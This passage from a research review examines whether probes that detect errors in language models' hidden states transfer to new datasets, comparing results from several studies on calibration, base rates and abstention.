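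The probes fell below 0.5 on HaluEval, where they scored 0.18 to 0.47. New probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 to 0.99, and Cho and colleagues conclude that a correctness signal was present in another direction. HaluEval is a poor dataset for showing this. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.977 there with a newly trained probe, but only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA, so its probe probably did not work by recognizing true statements. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval using only word overlap between answers, which also suggests that the probe used clues in the text.

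TruthfulQA may have clues of its own, since its wrong answers repeat popular misconceptions and may be worded differently from the right ones. Cho and colleagues ruled out length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.54. They also put phrases such as "Simply put" before the answers, and the probe for Qwen2-7B still scored 0.926 on new questions. But adding these phrases doesn't change the answers' own wording, so the test can't rule out clues there. If the probes relied on such clues, the failed transfer is weak evidence about either domain recognition or error detection.

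### Training on several datasets

If a probe fails because it has learned one dataset's version of a common signal, training on more datasets should help. Cho and colleagues trained probes on three of the four main datasets and measured transfer to the fourth, which was held out each time. The table shows average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. For comparison, the last column shows what probes with a slightly different setup achieve when trained and tested on the same dataset.

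| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three other datasets | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

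For Qwen2-7B, the probe trained on other datasets did almost as well as one trained on the test dataset. Qwen2-7B's hidden states must therefore contain a sign of correctness common to these datasets, which the probe trained only on TruthfulQA mostly missed. The GPT-2 models gained little. They are also the only models in the table without instruction tuning, so their size may not be the reason.

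The gains in the table are less certain than they appear, because the paper's detailed transfer results don't match its averages. For Qwen2-1.5B, the detailed results for TruthfulQA-only training average 0.65, not the reported 0.53, which would reduce the gain from 0.32 to 0.20. For GPT-2-Large, they average 0.56, which would leave no gain.

Some of the improvement may also come from a shared format, since SciQ and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice. Llama-3.2-3B gained 24 and 23 points on these two, and its average gain of 15 points implies no gain on FEVER. But Mistral-7B's largest implied gain is on FEVER, so format can't explain all of the improvement.

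A developer might not need a probe for these datasets. Asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was right gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on all three without training. The same method scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA, where the model has often learned the misconception being tested.

### Supplied answers and the model's own

Cho and colleagues supplied the answers that their probes judged, whereas an abstention model has to judge what the answering model wrote. They tested the same detector on both kinds of answer for Qwen2-7B on CommonsenseQA. Its AUROC was 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers that the model chose itself. The samples had only 242 and 199 items, but the drop is too large to be noise.

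A likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are answers it rates as plausible. Many supplied wrong answers are ones the model would never give, and a probe can reject them by detecting that the model rates them as implausible. That signal is missing when the model itself gave the wrong answer. The scores of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA are therefore poor estimates of how well an abstention system would do, even on that dataset.

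### Addition errors in word problems

Probes for one narrow kind of error have transferred much better. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as "327+471=" and recorded its hidden states at the equals sign. They trained one probe to predict the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another to predict the correct one. They counted the answer as an error if the two probes disagreed. They also trained single classifiers to predict errors directly. Most of these detectors classified over 90% of answers correctly on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

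They then applied the detectors, without retraining, to word problems adapted from GSM8K. The model wrote each step as an equation, and about half of the 685 steps were wrong. Accuracy reached about 85%, close to that of detectors trained on the word problems themselves.

Recognizing hard additions probably can't explain the error detectors' results. Probes could already recover the digits of each problem's numbers from an early layer with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the error detectors were near chance in the early layers. They became accurate only in later layers, where the model's output takes shape.

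The transfer is also narrower than a move from trivia to mathematics. Sun and colleagues kept only problems that require only addition, and had the model write its steps in a format that ends in the same equals sign. The calculation therefore stayed almost the same in the new dataset, while the text around it changed.

### Checking for a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, chose what to measure by finding the parts of the hidden state that determine the model's answer. In their PriceTag task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct must say whether a price lies between two bounds, which involves comparing it with each bound. To find where the model represents such a comparison, they copied part of the hidden state from one question into the model's run on another and checked whether the output changed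 as it should if that part held the comparison's result.

Counterfactual simulation copies part of the hidden state from a new question into runs on questions that the model answered correctly. If the output of those runs matches the model's answer to the new question, the model probably used its normal mechanism, and the method predicts that the answer is right. The method doesn't train on wrong answers, so it can't memorize base rates.

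They tested it under ten changes to the input, such as typos, another language or a reworded prompt. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers from one changed version of a task, so a score that depended only on the version would have an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows one change for each of the five tasks. The ordinary probe uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The confidence column gives the best of four scores based on output probabilities.

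| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Ordinary probe, before | Ordinary probe, after | Confidence, after | Counterfactual simulation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name to complete a sentence, different language | 98% to 83% | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.739 | 0.931 |
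| MMLU, added distractor | 65% to 55% | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% to 92% | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best under eight of the ten changes and raised average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On PriceTag, changing the currency format lowered the model's accuracy by five points and removed most of the ordinary probe's ability to find errors, although the task was the same. The probe had apparently learned a sign of error specific to one way of writing the question.

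The method's advantage over confidence depends on knowing how the model solves the task. On MMLU, Huang and colleagues could use only the multiple-choice format that all the subjects share, and the gain was small. The method also has to identify the answer in the output. On PriceTag, a version that compared only the first few output tokens scored 0.624, no better than the confidence score.

### Conflicting results on other datasets

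Results for more general detectors conflict. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every method it tested performed no better than chance outside its training data. It recommends that researchers target narrower kinds of error, which fits the success with addition. But *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector for Qwen2.5-7B on every pairing of four datasets and found that it usually transferred well above chance. Most transfers had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and 0.75 to 0.93 when it could also use the answer.

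The question-only range shows a limit of the test. A probe can also transfer by recognizing types of questions that are hard in both datasets, such as questions about obscure people.

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the answering model. Kazei moved probes between ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA without retraining them. The probes for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, but the advantage collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. The datasets and the type of probe were the same for all three models, so a failed transfer with one model doesn't mean that the datasets share no error signal.

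### An unfamiliar dataset that is easier

The two explanations' predictions differ most for an unfamiliar dataset where the answering model is more accurate than on the training data, since only a predictor that detects errors should give high scores there. The 2020 study had no such dataset, and none of the experiments above clearly provides one. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, and their test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which would have hidden any rise in accuracy.

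*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the nearest match for a probe. Its probes predicted whether the intermediate answers in a model's reasoning were correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on the competition problems in MATH had an AUROC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.04 on GSM8K's school problems. A probe trained on GSM8K did no better, at 0.82 and 0.05.

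This would be strong evidence of error detection if the model's answers were right more often on GSM8K, but they may not have been. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had a worse Brier score on GSM8K (0.17) than on MATH (0.14), with nearly the same AUROC. Since most of the intermediate answers were right, this suggests that a smaller share were right on GSM8K. The good calibration could also mean that the two datasets had similar shares of right answers.

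Zhang and colleagues tested a probe trained on logic puzzles on AIME, a set of harder competition problems. It ranked answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80, but its calibration was worse, with an error of 0.31 against 0.10. A change in base rate can produce good ranking with poor calibration even in a predictor that detects errors, as it can for the MMLU predictor on TriviaQA.

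The same problem affects the evidence from easier datasets, most of which concerns calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained probes on models that evaluate other models' answers. The probes beat the other methods on a difficult benchmark, JudgeBench. On the easier RewardBench, they gave too few high scores, and for several models they did worse than the model's verbalized confidence. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that detectors of unsupported statements tended to reproduce the error rates of their training data and predicted too many errors on question answering datasets where errors were rare. One would expect both results from predictors that had learned base rates, but neither shows that the predictors had stopped ranking right answers above wrong ones.

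A correction that uses only a model's output probability can't recognize where a question came from, but it can still fail when moved from a harder dataset to an easier one. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted curves that convert these probabilities into estimates of accuracy. Curves fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder version, but curves fitted on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K.

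For users, the result can look just like domain recognition. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold on hard questions, aiming to keep errors below 10%. When the same threshold was applied to easy questions, the system answered none of them.
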